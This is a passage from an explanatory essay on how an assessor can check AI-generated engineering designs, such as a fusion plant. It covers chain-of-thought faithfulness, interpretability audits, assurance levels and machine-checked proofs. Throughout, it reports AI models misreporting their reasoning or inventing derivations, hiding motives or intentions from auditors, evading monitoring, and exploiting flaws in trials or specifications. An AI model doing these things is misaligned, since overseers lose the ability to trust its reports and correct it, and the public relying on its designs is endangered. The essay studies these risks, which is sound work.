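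Young also found, by counting keywords, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognize, but final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and leave most things out. Either way, an assessor who sees only the final answer misses most of the cases where the model mentioned the hint.

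Questions like these are easy enough that a model may not need to write anything down. Designing a plant takes long chains of dependent steps, which gives some reason to hope that a model relies on its written reasoning there. Findings about the newest models weaken that hope. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models, and able to complete many more tasks without it. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible.

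### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint experiments can show that a model left something out of its account. In a few simple cases, researchers have also compared a model's account with the computation itself. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimates the total at roughly 92, while a parallel one works out that the last digit must be 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model probably learned to describe arithmetic from people's written descriptions, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

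The model's account misdescribes how it calculated the answer, but it is still a perfectly good reason to believe that the answer is 95, because anyone can follow the school method and confirm it. The same researchers found a worse case when they asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute. The model claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the invented steps as a derivation. A sound derivation that played no part in producing the answer reads just like an invented one, so the assessor can tell them apart only by checking the steps.

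When Anthropic published this kind of tracing, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a safety argument for a power plant would run to many thousands of words.

### Explanations that predict behavior

There is a more hopeful way to test an explanation. If a model really decides on the grounds it states, those grounds should help an observer predict what it will decide next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. A second AI system saw a model's answer for one patient and predicted its answer for the other, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

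gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 30%, because the error rate falls from 30% to 21%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations of themselves were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that gave the same answer. This suggests a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack.

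Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five systems making predictions got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An assessor can use the same method to test the model's stated reasons. If the model calls a coil safe because either discharge circuit can drain it, the assessor can delete one circuit from the drawings, then both, and ask again each time. With one circuit left, a single failure is enough to overheat the coil, and the model's answer should mention this. If the model still calls the coil safe with no circuits at all, its original answer was not based on the circuits. The assessor needs only a chat window to run this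 test.

### What more access would add

An assessor who sees only the model's answers can test them by adding deliberate faults to the design, altering it in other ways, rewording the question, or asking the reverse question. If the model answers yes to both "Is the plant safe?" and "Does the plant have a serious fault?", its answers contradict each other and give no evidence about the plant's safety.

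The reasoning text adds the doubts and dead ends that the answer leaves out. It may reveal that the model guessed a material's strength, or that it never ran a calculation the answer relies on. Davies and Bearman set out three ways in which such a text can mislead, with a test for each:

- The model has already settled on an answer and the text justifies it afterwards. Planted hints can bring this out.
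- The model needs to write in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can alter the text or cut it short and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- The exact wording carries hidden content. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether the model then does worse.

No single test catches all three, and none of the three leading American developers publishes a full set of results. Outsiders cannot repeat the developers' own tests without the raw reasoning text. Companies have reason to guard that text because competitors could train on it, but several developers have shared it with the evaluation organization METR under agreed terms. The assessor of a terawatt plant should insist on the raw text from the sessions that produced the design rather than a summary.

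In principle, the remedy for a model whose words are unreliable is access to its internals, the numbers inside it as it works. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Pando*. They trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used at most four of ten listed facts. Some versions learned to explain the true rule, some learned to explain a false one with confidence, and some received no training in explanation. Another AI system saw ten of a version's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool for reading internals, and had to predict the rest.

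Asking the model for explanations worked at least as well as any of the tools when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with the best tools, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. Several more elaborate methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues chose simple rules and a small model, and point out that a method that works poorly in those conditions is unlikely to work in a real audit.

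A newer technique describes a model's internal activity in sentences. Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's activity, and a third copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A closer reconstruction indicates a better description. When the researchers tested the technique on a model they had given a hidden motive, an auditor using it uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, even about the text the model has just read, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods.

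That is a real improvement, but a clean result from such an audit is still weak evidence. Suppose the assessor gives a 10% chance that the fusion plant's designer has a hidden motive to pass bad designs. If an audit would find such a motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to 8.6%.

Training records can show what the raters rewarded, how much training data covered the relevant physics, and whether the developer penalized the model for writing certain things in its reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties can teach a model to hide an intention instead of dropping it. In earlier trials with the same hidden motive, auditors succeeded by tracing the model's odd behavior to the data that caused it. But such data may be very rare in everything a model was trained on, or may not form an identifiable set.

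Most of this access helps with misreporting and with the effects of reward. It does much less about plain ignorance. An honest model that has overlooked a fault will look honest at every level of access. (Asking a second model may help, if it does not share the first one's blind spots.)

### The AI Assurance Levels

Someone assessing a power plant will rarely be equipped to inspect an AI company and would have to rely on auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence such an audit deserves. "Assurance" here means what auditors mean by it, the degree of confidence in a conclusion, not a statement that something is safe. The dates in the table are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

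| Level | Typical access | What can still escape the auditors | Expected readiness and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with several versions of a system, including its reasoning text, and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment; abilities that only skilled prompting brings out | Already possible; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in whatever they did not sample | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
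| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027; perhaps several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027; perhaps several million dollars a year |

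Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which is harder to accept if the company also stands to profit from the plant.

At AAL-2, auditors do check whether the model they examined is the one the company deploys. For the fusion plant, the assessor would also want to know that the same model produced the drawings. A company may run dozens of versions with different tools and settings, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to any of these can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

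The higher levels are mainly meant to rule out deception by the company. But a model could also mislead its own developers, and even at AAL-3 the auditors may be unaware of weaknesses in the methods developers use to make models behave as intended. All four levels cover only the AI company and its systems, so even a perfect audit result would not show whether the coils overheat or the plant has other faults.

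### Faithful reasons that are wrong, and designs that need none

Even if the assessor could read the model's real reasons in full, those reasons could be mistaken. The engineers at CERN did their own analysis of a helium leak and still underestimated it. In the fusion example, suppose the model passes half of all faulty designs, four-fifths of them because it misses the fault and one-fifth because it misreports (an invented split). Perfectly faithful reasoning would remove only the misreports, lowering the false-safe rate from 50% to 40% and the chance of a fault after an assurance from 2.6% to 2.1%. The gain would be larger if people could also find the mistakes in the model's reasons, but that further reduction would come from their own judgment of the design.

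A sound check does not always require the designer's reasons, as with NASA's evolved antenna or the sum of 36 and 59. If an assessor can test a property of the plant directly, it doesn't matter whether the model's account of that property is faithful, invented or missing.

The assessor's ability to check either the plant itself or the model's error rate on such plants limits how much an assurance is worth. The argument at the start of this section is therefore slightly wrong to call for the model's actual reasons. Faithful reasons do help the assessor decide what to check, and they matter most where no direct check exists.

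### When a track record counts

An opaque model can earn trust through its record, but only if it is the right kind of record. Suppose the model has already designed 200 plants and called all of them safe, and none has shown a fault. The assessor can't estimate the model's false-safe rate from this record, because it includes no faulty designs. But if the 200 plants resemble the new one and have run long enough for faults to appear, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such designs are faulty. That is a good reason to start from a fault probability below 5%, and it would be just as good a reason if the model had never commented on safety.

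The model's statement that a design is safe counts as evidence only if the model's record includes faulty designs, with verdicts it gave before anyone knew the outcomes. Someone other than the model must have established those outcomes. The designs should involve the same sort of physics as the new one, and the verdicts should come from the same version of the model. If a regulator has 30 such faulty designs and the model caught the fault in 27, the false-safe rate is about 10%, which gives the 0.52% chance of a fault from the first calculation. But with only 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%, which would raise the chance of a fault to 1.2%.

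A model's track record also applies only to the kind of claim it was tested on. After Zhou and Sengupta's test of Claude Opus 5.5, a chip engineer could reasonably begin to rely on the model for tracing connections while still simulating the frequencies, which it often misjudged. Such records are easy to build when a simulation can check each case in minutes and a failure hurts nobody.

Engineers could do something similar for some parts of the fusion plant. They can build dozens of coils and switches, deliberately make some of them defective, and compare the model's predictions with the test results. After a few hundred trials, the model's statement that a coil will drain in thirty seconds might deserve real weight. But there would be no such record for its statement that the fusion reaction will stay stable at a terawatt, because nobody has ever run a reaction like it.

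## Whether people must understand the design, and how to make it understandable

Without a record of how often the model is right about reactions like this one, the assessor could instead adopt Sahai's demand that people understand the plant before anyone builds it. In autumn 2026 people argued over much the same demand, mostly about medicine and mathematics.

### A cancer treatment that nobody understands

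In a public lecture at Caltech in October 2026, Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment that an AI had produced. The treatment would have a formal certificate of correctness (a proof that a computer has checked) and would have passed a phase 3 trial, the large patient trial that is usually the last before approval. But no human would understand how the AI found it. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, reports that critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome the treatment.

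The critics are right about the patient, because someone who will otherwise die within months has little to lose from a hidden fault. Doctors have also often used a drug long before anyone could explain it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. But a regulator decides for everyone who might take the treatment, including people with early cancers who have good alternatives. The fusion plant's neighbors are more like those people than like the dying patient, since they can get their electricity elsewhere.

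Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks that people who defend understanding lose the argument as soon as they treat it as a state of mind, because a state of mind seems optional compared with a cure. She is concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. In her reading, Tao's scenario depends on the possibility that the AI exploited a weakness in the trial to get its treatment through. For example, if the trial counted how many tumors had shrunk after six months, a drug could shrink tumors and still shorten lives. Hullman also wants someone to be answerable for a claim, which means being able to explain its basis and respond to challenges.

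A second trial that counted deaths would reveal the problem with that drug even if nobody understood how it worked. So the possibility of a flawed trial is partly a reason to run better trials. But someone has to suspect a trial's weakness before they can design one that avoids it, and it is hard to know what to suspect when nobody knows how the drug works.

The scenario leaves open whether anyone can explain how the treatment works. Even if people don't know how the AI found it, a chemist might still be able to explain how it kills a tumor, and then only the model is opaque. The patient has more reason to worry if nobody can explain the drug either, and the assessor faces that situation with the fusion plant.

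Tao (2026) sets a stricter standard for his own subject in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, proposing that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Online collections of open problems already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them no expert has yet volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives a more famous example, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which came with a computer-checkable proof. The paper raises the possibility that people will also come to test and use technologies without the concepts to understand why they work.

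Tao's rule applies only partly to power plants. He objects that other mathematicians cannot digest an unexplained proof and build on it, but he does not suggest that such a proof is likely to be false. His objection matters a great deal to mathematics but has little to do with whether a magnet coil will overheat. An unexplained proof can also wait years for an explanation without hurting anyone, whereas an assessor must eventually approve or reject a plant.

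*The Open-Box Fallacy* gives some reasons to doubt that understanding a system is enough. It cites a clinical AI system whose internals carried information about hazards far more reliably than its answers reflected it, with a gap of 53 percentage points. Seeing that a system has registered a danger does not make the system act on it. Konrad and colleagues would instead approve opaque systems on outside evidence, ranging from proofs to clinical trials.

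The outside evidence is also often missing. They themselves cite a review which found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a forward-looking study of how the device performs after release. An assessor who relies on monitoring instead of understanding the design should find out who will do the monitoring, and whether it could detect a fault in time to shut the plant down.

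### A circuit with parts connected to nothing

Understanding a design should help an assessor predict how it will behave in untested conditions, notice hazards that nobody has listed, and repair it when it fails. A small circuit from 1996 shows how much people can miss without that understanding.

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, described a circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The algorithm could use a ten-by-ten corner of a chip made of simple cells whose logic and wiring a computer can rearrange. The circuit had to put out one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. An engineer would normally use a clock signal to time the incoming waves, but Thompson did not supply one. The algorithm tried each candidate on the real chip and bred from the ones that separated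 the tones best. After a few thousand generations, it produced a circuit that separated them perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at a constant value to find which ones affected the output. He could hold about two thirds of them constant with no effect. A few of the others had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. Holding some of these constant added stray pulses to the output or made it respond a little late. Holding another constant made the circuit perform very badly, even though that cell's own output wasn't connected to anything. These cells presumably affected their neighbors by some physical route that was not on the wiring diagram, such as the power supply or the electrical fields between the wires.

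The circuit worked over a range of about 10°C, the range the laboratory happened to experience while the algorithm was running, and performed worse outside it. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip, with supposedly identical cells, its score dropped by about 7%. The circuit also did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit, but not how it measured time.

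Suppose an assessor had received this circuit with its wiring diagram and a perfect test report from a room at 20°C. The assessor could not have told from the diagram that the circuit could fail on a warm afternoon. Someone who knew that the circuit kept time by the speed of its own transistors, and that heat changes that speed, would have expected trouble before testing anything. The diagram would also have misled anyone making a hazard list. STPA analysts trace the paths by which one part can affect another. They would have found no path from the odd cells to the output, and an engineer might have deleted those cells as waste.

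But after moving the circuit, Thompson ran the algorithm for about another hundred generations, and the circuit worked perfectly again. So people can sometimes repair what they do not understand, as long as they can tolerate thousands of failures along the way, which is easy with a tone detector but out of the question with a terawatt plant.

Wider testing can also make up for some gaps in understanding. Thompson and Layzell later ran each candidate on several chips kept in different conditions, and the algorithm then produced a circuit that worked on all of them. They knew which conditions to vary from studying the earlier circuit.

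Mathematicians describe similar benefits. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, write that a good proof comes with a causal narrative that shows which steps are crucial and which are routine. This helps readers judge whether the argument will work in other settings. Readers who know the strategy can also often repair a local error, such as a misplaced minus sign. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If Cohn is right, an assessor cannot leave the understanding to the AI and just ask it for answers, because the assessor would not know what to ask.

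Engineers who understand a design can still miss serious faults. The engineers at CERN understood their magnets well and still underestimated the helium leak. Suppose engineers who understood the fusion plant well would find six out of ten serious hidden faults (an invented share). If they looked and found none, the assessor's 5% probability of such a fault would fall to about 2.1%.

### Chips that work before anyone can explain them

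Radio engineers already approve designs that they cannot explain. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip will behave, much faster than a full physics simulation can. A search program can then try huge numbers of patterns and select one within minutes, where an engineer might need weeks. When the group published this work in *Nature Communications*, Sengupta said that the resulting shapes can perform better than conventional ones, but that people cannot really understand them. He also said the method has pitfalls that human designers still have to correct.

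It is reasonable to approve such a part based on measurements because of its physics. The metal pattern adds no energy of its own, and at ordinary signal strengths it is linear, meaning that its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each. An engineer who sweeps a test signal across the frequency band therefore measures nearly everything the part will do in that band. The remaining uncertainties are mostly the effects of heat, aging and small differences in manufacture, which engineers know how to test for.

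Thompson's circuit was nonlinear, as is the hot gas in a fusion plant. In such systems, doubling a disturbance may far more than double its effect, and two disturbances that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, so a good result at half power is only limited evidence about full power. The assessor can accept unexplained designs more readily where a known law of physics limits how much they can do between the tested points.

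Whole processors are harder to check than metal patterns because they have so many possible states. In *Academia x Industry*, a perspective from chip designers at Meta, New York University and Stanford, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that people who design chips with AI sometimes cannot explain why the AI's solution works. The paper also reports many cases where AI has written both the design and its tests, which engineers have traditionally kept separate. A mistake is much more serious in a chip than in an app because a software update cannot repair silicon.

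Lee and Zhang's group worries particularly about knowledge that nobody wrote down. An experienced engineer may know why one circuit is allowed to break a timing rule, or how to work around a power problem that occurs with a certain manufacturing process. An AI has no access to a rule that exists only in someone's head, so its design may break that rule. Once that person has retired, there may be nobody left to notice. The group wants engineers to write such rules down in machine-readable form. It also wants engineers to have done each main task themselves at least once, because people who have never struggled with a decision will find it hard to judge how an AI made it.

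An assessor could do something similar before commissioning a design. Somebody who has spent thirty years on high-voltage switches may know never to run two backup cables through the same duct, but may have had no reason to write that down. If the specification for the fusion plant doesn't include that rule, an AI looking for the shortest cable route could easily break it.

### Asking for familiar parts and separate modules

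An assessor can send back an opaque design, but it is better to tell the developer beforehand what kind of design the assessor will consider.

One such condition is that the AI may use only components that engineers already know. This can rule out better designs. NASA's engineers reported an efficiency of 93% for a pair of evolved antennas on the Space Technology 5 mission, against 38% for a conventional pair. A rule against unfamiliar shapes would have more than halved that efficiency. For the fusion plant, the rule would exclude the new way of sustaining fusion, which is the reason for building it. The assessor could still insist on ordinary coils, pumps and switches everywhere else. The assessor would then have only one unfamiliar part to investigate and could rely on existing records of how the others fail.

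A modular design can save far more work. Suppose the plant has fifty switches, each open or closed, and the assessor wants to know whether any combination is dangerous. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and a computer that simulated a million of them every second would take around 36 years. Now suppose the designer sorts the switches into ten modules of five, and no module can affect another. Each module has 32 combinations, so engineers need to check just 320.

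The saving depends entirely on the modules not affecting each other. Real modules have to interact somewhere, so engineers specify exactly what may pass between them, such as a current below some limit, and check each module against the whole permitted range. They also have to look for unintended connections. Thompson's odd cells only appeared to be separate from the rest of the circuit, and two coils in different modules can push on each other through their magnetic fields. Engineers can test for these connections by disturbing one module and measuring whether the others change.

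Separate modules cost more because they cannot share parts. Ten modules that each need emergency power may need ten batteries, while a more interconnected design would need only three. But the ten batteries are less likely to fail together, so some of the extra spending improves safety directly.

### Taking parts away

If the developer has already finished an opaque design, engineers can try Thompson's method of disabling one part at a time and seeing what changes. For the fusion plant, they would do this in simulation, and also on test stands for parts small enough to fit. The results show which parts matter to a given function and can reveal connections missing from the drawings.

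The results are easy to misread, though. Konrad and colleagues point to work by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who tried the methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor. The chip is simple by modern standards, and engineers understand it completely. When Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one by one, the loss of certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but left two other video games working. Those transistors carried out small general operations, such as addition, that *Donkey Kong* needed at that moment. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude instead that they were responsible for the game itself.

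Backups cause the opposite mistake. If engineers disable one of a coil's two discharge circuits, the other still drains the coil, so they might conclude that the first has no purpose. They would have to disable both to learn what either is for. A plant with a thousand parts has 499,500 pairs, too many to try on a test stand, so engineers need some idea of how the plant works to choose which pairs to try.

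### Training for explanations that a weaker reader can check

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that are easier to check. OpenAI researchers tried this on primary-school math word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. In some runs the prover earned its reward by convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others it played a "sneaky" role and earned its reward by convincing the verifier with wrong ones. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions too, and the game continued for several rounds.

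The researchers tried the game because training a model only to get the right answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. When models were trained with the game instead, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and harder for the sneaky prover to fool, although only the small verifier had judged solutions during the training.

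Models trained to produce checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as models trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model purely to solve problems, then training a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a weaker reader can check them, without changing the answers. Meanwhile, the most capable commercial models have become less legible, as OpenAI itself found with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

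For the fusion plant, the harder problem is the training data. The verifier in these games was trained on problems with known answers, which nobody has for radically new power plants. A developer could train on pumps and bridges and hope that the habit of writing checkable explanations carries over. It might, because laying out an argument in small steps is useful in any field. But a translator can only rewrite the description of a design. If the plant's fifty switches all affect one another, a clearer description will make that easier to understand but won't reduce the million billion combinations the assessor faces.

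A clear text can also make people think they understand when they don't. Tao complains in his essay that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past or even obscure the new ones. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful passage shows the reader where the author struggled, and polishing the text removes these signs. An assessor reading a polished safety argument loses the same clues about where to read carefully.

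Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, warn that people can find an explanation clear and feel confident about it without understanding it. They argue that what counts as enough understanding depends on the person and the purpose. A magnet engineer and a fire chief, for example, need to understand different things about the plant. They add that a community can understand a technology that no member understands alone, provided its members can find and combine what each of them knows, examine their disagreements, and keep doing so as people leave.

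Tao's test, an expert-level talk, would be a poor test on its own because an AI could write the talk. Predictions are harder to fake, so the assessor could choose twenty changes to the plant, such as a blocked pipe or a warmer coil. Before anyone runs the simulation, the engineers would write down whether each change will trigger a shutdown. If shutdown and no shutdown are equally likely, someone guessing would get at least eighteen right about once in 5,000 attempts. The test only works if the engineers don't ask the AI for help during it and the AI didn't make the simulation.

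### Whether checking is easier than designing

Assessors who could not have designed a plant can judge it only if checking a design is easier than inventing one.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that in nearly every field of research and development, people find it much easier to verify a solution than to come up with one. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose doubt that people could verify the most important things an AI might propose did not, Christiano argued, fit this practical experience. Some arithmetic problems are also easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do.

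Wentworth objected later that year in a post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from looking at problems like the one above, which people study because their solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he noted that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

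Wentworth's example is correct, but an assessor doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can require every program to come with an easily checked reason why it will stop, such as a counter that starts at 100 and goes down by one on every pass. This rule rejects many programs that would have stopped, but it is still a good rule if enough useful programs can satisfy it. Requiring a design to use modules or familiar parts works the same way. Nobody yet knows whether a terawatt fusion plant can meet such a rule and still work.

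Safety is hard to check because it is a claim that something never happens. If the fusion plant has a dangerous combination of switches, anyone who knows the combination can demonstrate the danger with a single simulation. To show that there is no such combination, engineers must try them all or find an argument that covers them all. Such an argument is easier to check if it is a mathematical proof. In his lecture slides, Tao describes mathematics as unusual among disciplines because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, a computer can check one, and no experiment is necessary.

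A checker can miss the error in a long argument even if every step looks checkable. Christiano himself helped identify this problem in a 2020 report with Beth Barnes on debates between AI systems. They found that a debater could build a wrong argument from so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knew it was wrong but could not say where. If a safety argument has 1,000 steps and the assessor is 99.9% sure of each, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%, assuming errors are independent.

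Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow hot air out of the house, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Wentworth took their good reviews as evidence that buyers can own a product for years without noticing a basic flaw. Christiano thought the loss of cooling was smaller than Wentworth believed, and that the buyers were not being so foolish. In 2016, six years before this argument, US energy regulators had adopted a test that accounts for the leaking air. The flaw was easy to measure for people who knew to measure it, as was the temperature problem in Thompson's circuit.

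Christiano's appeal to experience is also limited because it mostly concerns colleagues who were trying to produce good work. An engineer reviewing a colleague's bridge can expect mistakes to be scattered more or less at random, so spot checks will find some of them. If a designer has searched for whatever satisfies the reviewer, the remaining mistakes will tend to be where the reviewer does not look. Training that rewards approval is enough to cause this, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. A developer can also cause it by submitting fifty versions of a design and building the first one that passes.

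## Asking for a proof that a computer can check

A person checking a long safety argument is likely to miss an error somewhere. A computer can check every step almost without fail, but only if the author writes the argument in a formal language that the computer can process. An argument that passes this check is called a machine-checked proof.

In a proof that a computer can check, every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, from "if the valve is closed, no fuel flows" and "the valve is closed", a rule allows the line "no fuel flows". The checking program only compares the form of the lines with the rule, so it needs no information about valves. If any line is neither an assumption nor allowed by a rule, the program rejects the whole proof. Finding a proof can take years, but the program that checks it can be very short. *Provably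 safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one that is only 300 lines long and can check proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

The author of a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy if a computer checks the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it does no harm if language models invent nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. For the exact statement proved, how often the checker accepts a bad proof matters, rather than the model's false-safe rate.

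The proof can also be far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a proof of that theorem in Lean, a widely used proof language. The proof came to 13 million lines, which would take a person about fifteen months to read at one line a second, eight hours a day. Checking it also took a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recounts that his own computer ran out of memory, and that he did not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

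### Provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to control very capable AI systems by requiring proofs that a computer can check. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification. They would build hardware that runs only programs with such a proof, and extend the idea to machines such as DNA synthesizers, which would make a molecule only if somebody had proved it safe.

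Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discover how to do the task, write the specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them spot omissions, and AI would do most of the rest. They expect neural networks to make the discoveries but not to be the finished product, because their workings are too messy to verify. For the fusion plant, the AI could use any method to learn how to control the reaction, but would have to hand over the controller as ordinary code with a proof attached.

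The DNA example also shows where the proposal is weakest. A checker can confirm that a molecule meets a specification, but nobody can yet write a specification of "safe for humans", or a model of the human body that could be used to prove a molecule safe.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues named the general scheme guaranteed safe AI and described its three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The specification can allow some risk. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing.

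A proof of this kind can cover continuous physics as well as software. Suppose the fusion reaction heats a metal part by at most 2 degrees a second, and the coolant cools the part each second by a tenth of the temperature difference between them. When the part is 20 degrees hotter than the coolant, it loses 2 degrees a second, which is at least as much as it gains. So if it starts less than 20 degrees above the coolant, it will never rise more than 20 degrees above it, however the heating varies within that limit. This proof requires no simulation. Engineers call the 20-degree line a barrier, and for a complicated system an AI can search for a barrier and a small program can check it. The check works even if nobody can explain the design, provided the equations are right.

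The UK has been funding work on these methods since mid-2024 through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The programme was originally meant to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely than before.

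The programme has also moved away from physical systems, at least for now. In November 2025 it dropped a planned machine-learning phase because its leaders expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). It put the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for modeling and proof. ARIA then cancelled a second funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes, and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects instead. Industrial process control and energy grids remain possible later uses, but the programme ends in 2027, so an assessor should not count on it for a worked example of a verified power plant.

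### A shutdown rule for the fusion plant

Take one rule for the invented plant: if coolant flow falls below a limit, the plant shuts down within two seconds. Let flow(*t*) be the flow at time *t*, and *L* the limit. Let shutdown(*u*) mean that at time *u* the fuel valve is closed and every coil is connected to its discharge circuits. With times in seconds, the rule becomes:

for every time *t*: if flow(*t*) < *L*, then there is a time *u*, with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 2, such that shutdown(*u*)

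To prove this, the AI needs three facts about the plant (again with invented figures):

1. The controller reads the flow every 0.1 seconds, and each reading is correct.
2. Whenever a reading is below *L*, the controller's program sends a shutdown order within 0.1 seconds.
3. The plant is shut down within 1.5 seconds of the order.

The AI can prove the second fact from the program itself. The first and third are assumptions about physical parts, which the checker takes as given. The delays add up to at most 1.7 seconds, so the rule seems to hold.

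It doesn't, and the checker would reject any attempt to prove it. If the flow dips for a twentieth of a second between two readings, no reading shows the dip and no order follows. A thousand tests could easily miss this, because pumps rarely fail so briefly. The engineers could buy a faster sensor, or they could weaken the rule:

for every time *t*: if flow(*s*) < *L* for every *s* from *t* to *t* + 0.1, then there is a time *u*, with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 2, such that shutdown(*u*)

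Every dip that long includes a reading, so the proof now succeeds. It covers every possible pattern of flow, including patterns nobody would think to test, as long as the three facts hold. It does not show whether a shorter dip could damage a coil, or whether two seconds is soon enough.

The formal rule has another gap, which is easy to miss in the English version. It only requires the plant to be shut down at one moment, so a controller could obey it by shutting down and restarting half a second later. A careful engineer would add that the plant stays off until an operator restarts it. An AI searching for the most power the rules allow might find the gap before the engineer does.

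### A proof that passes because its condition never occurs

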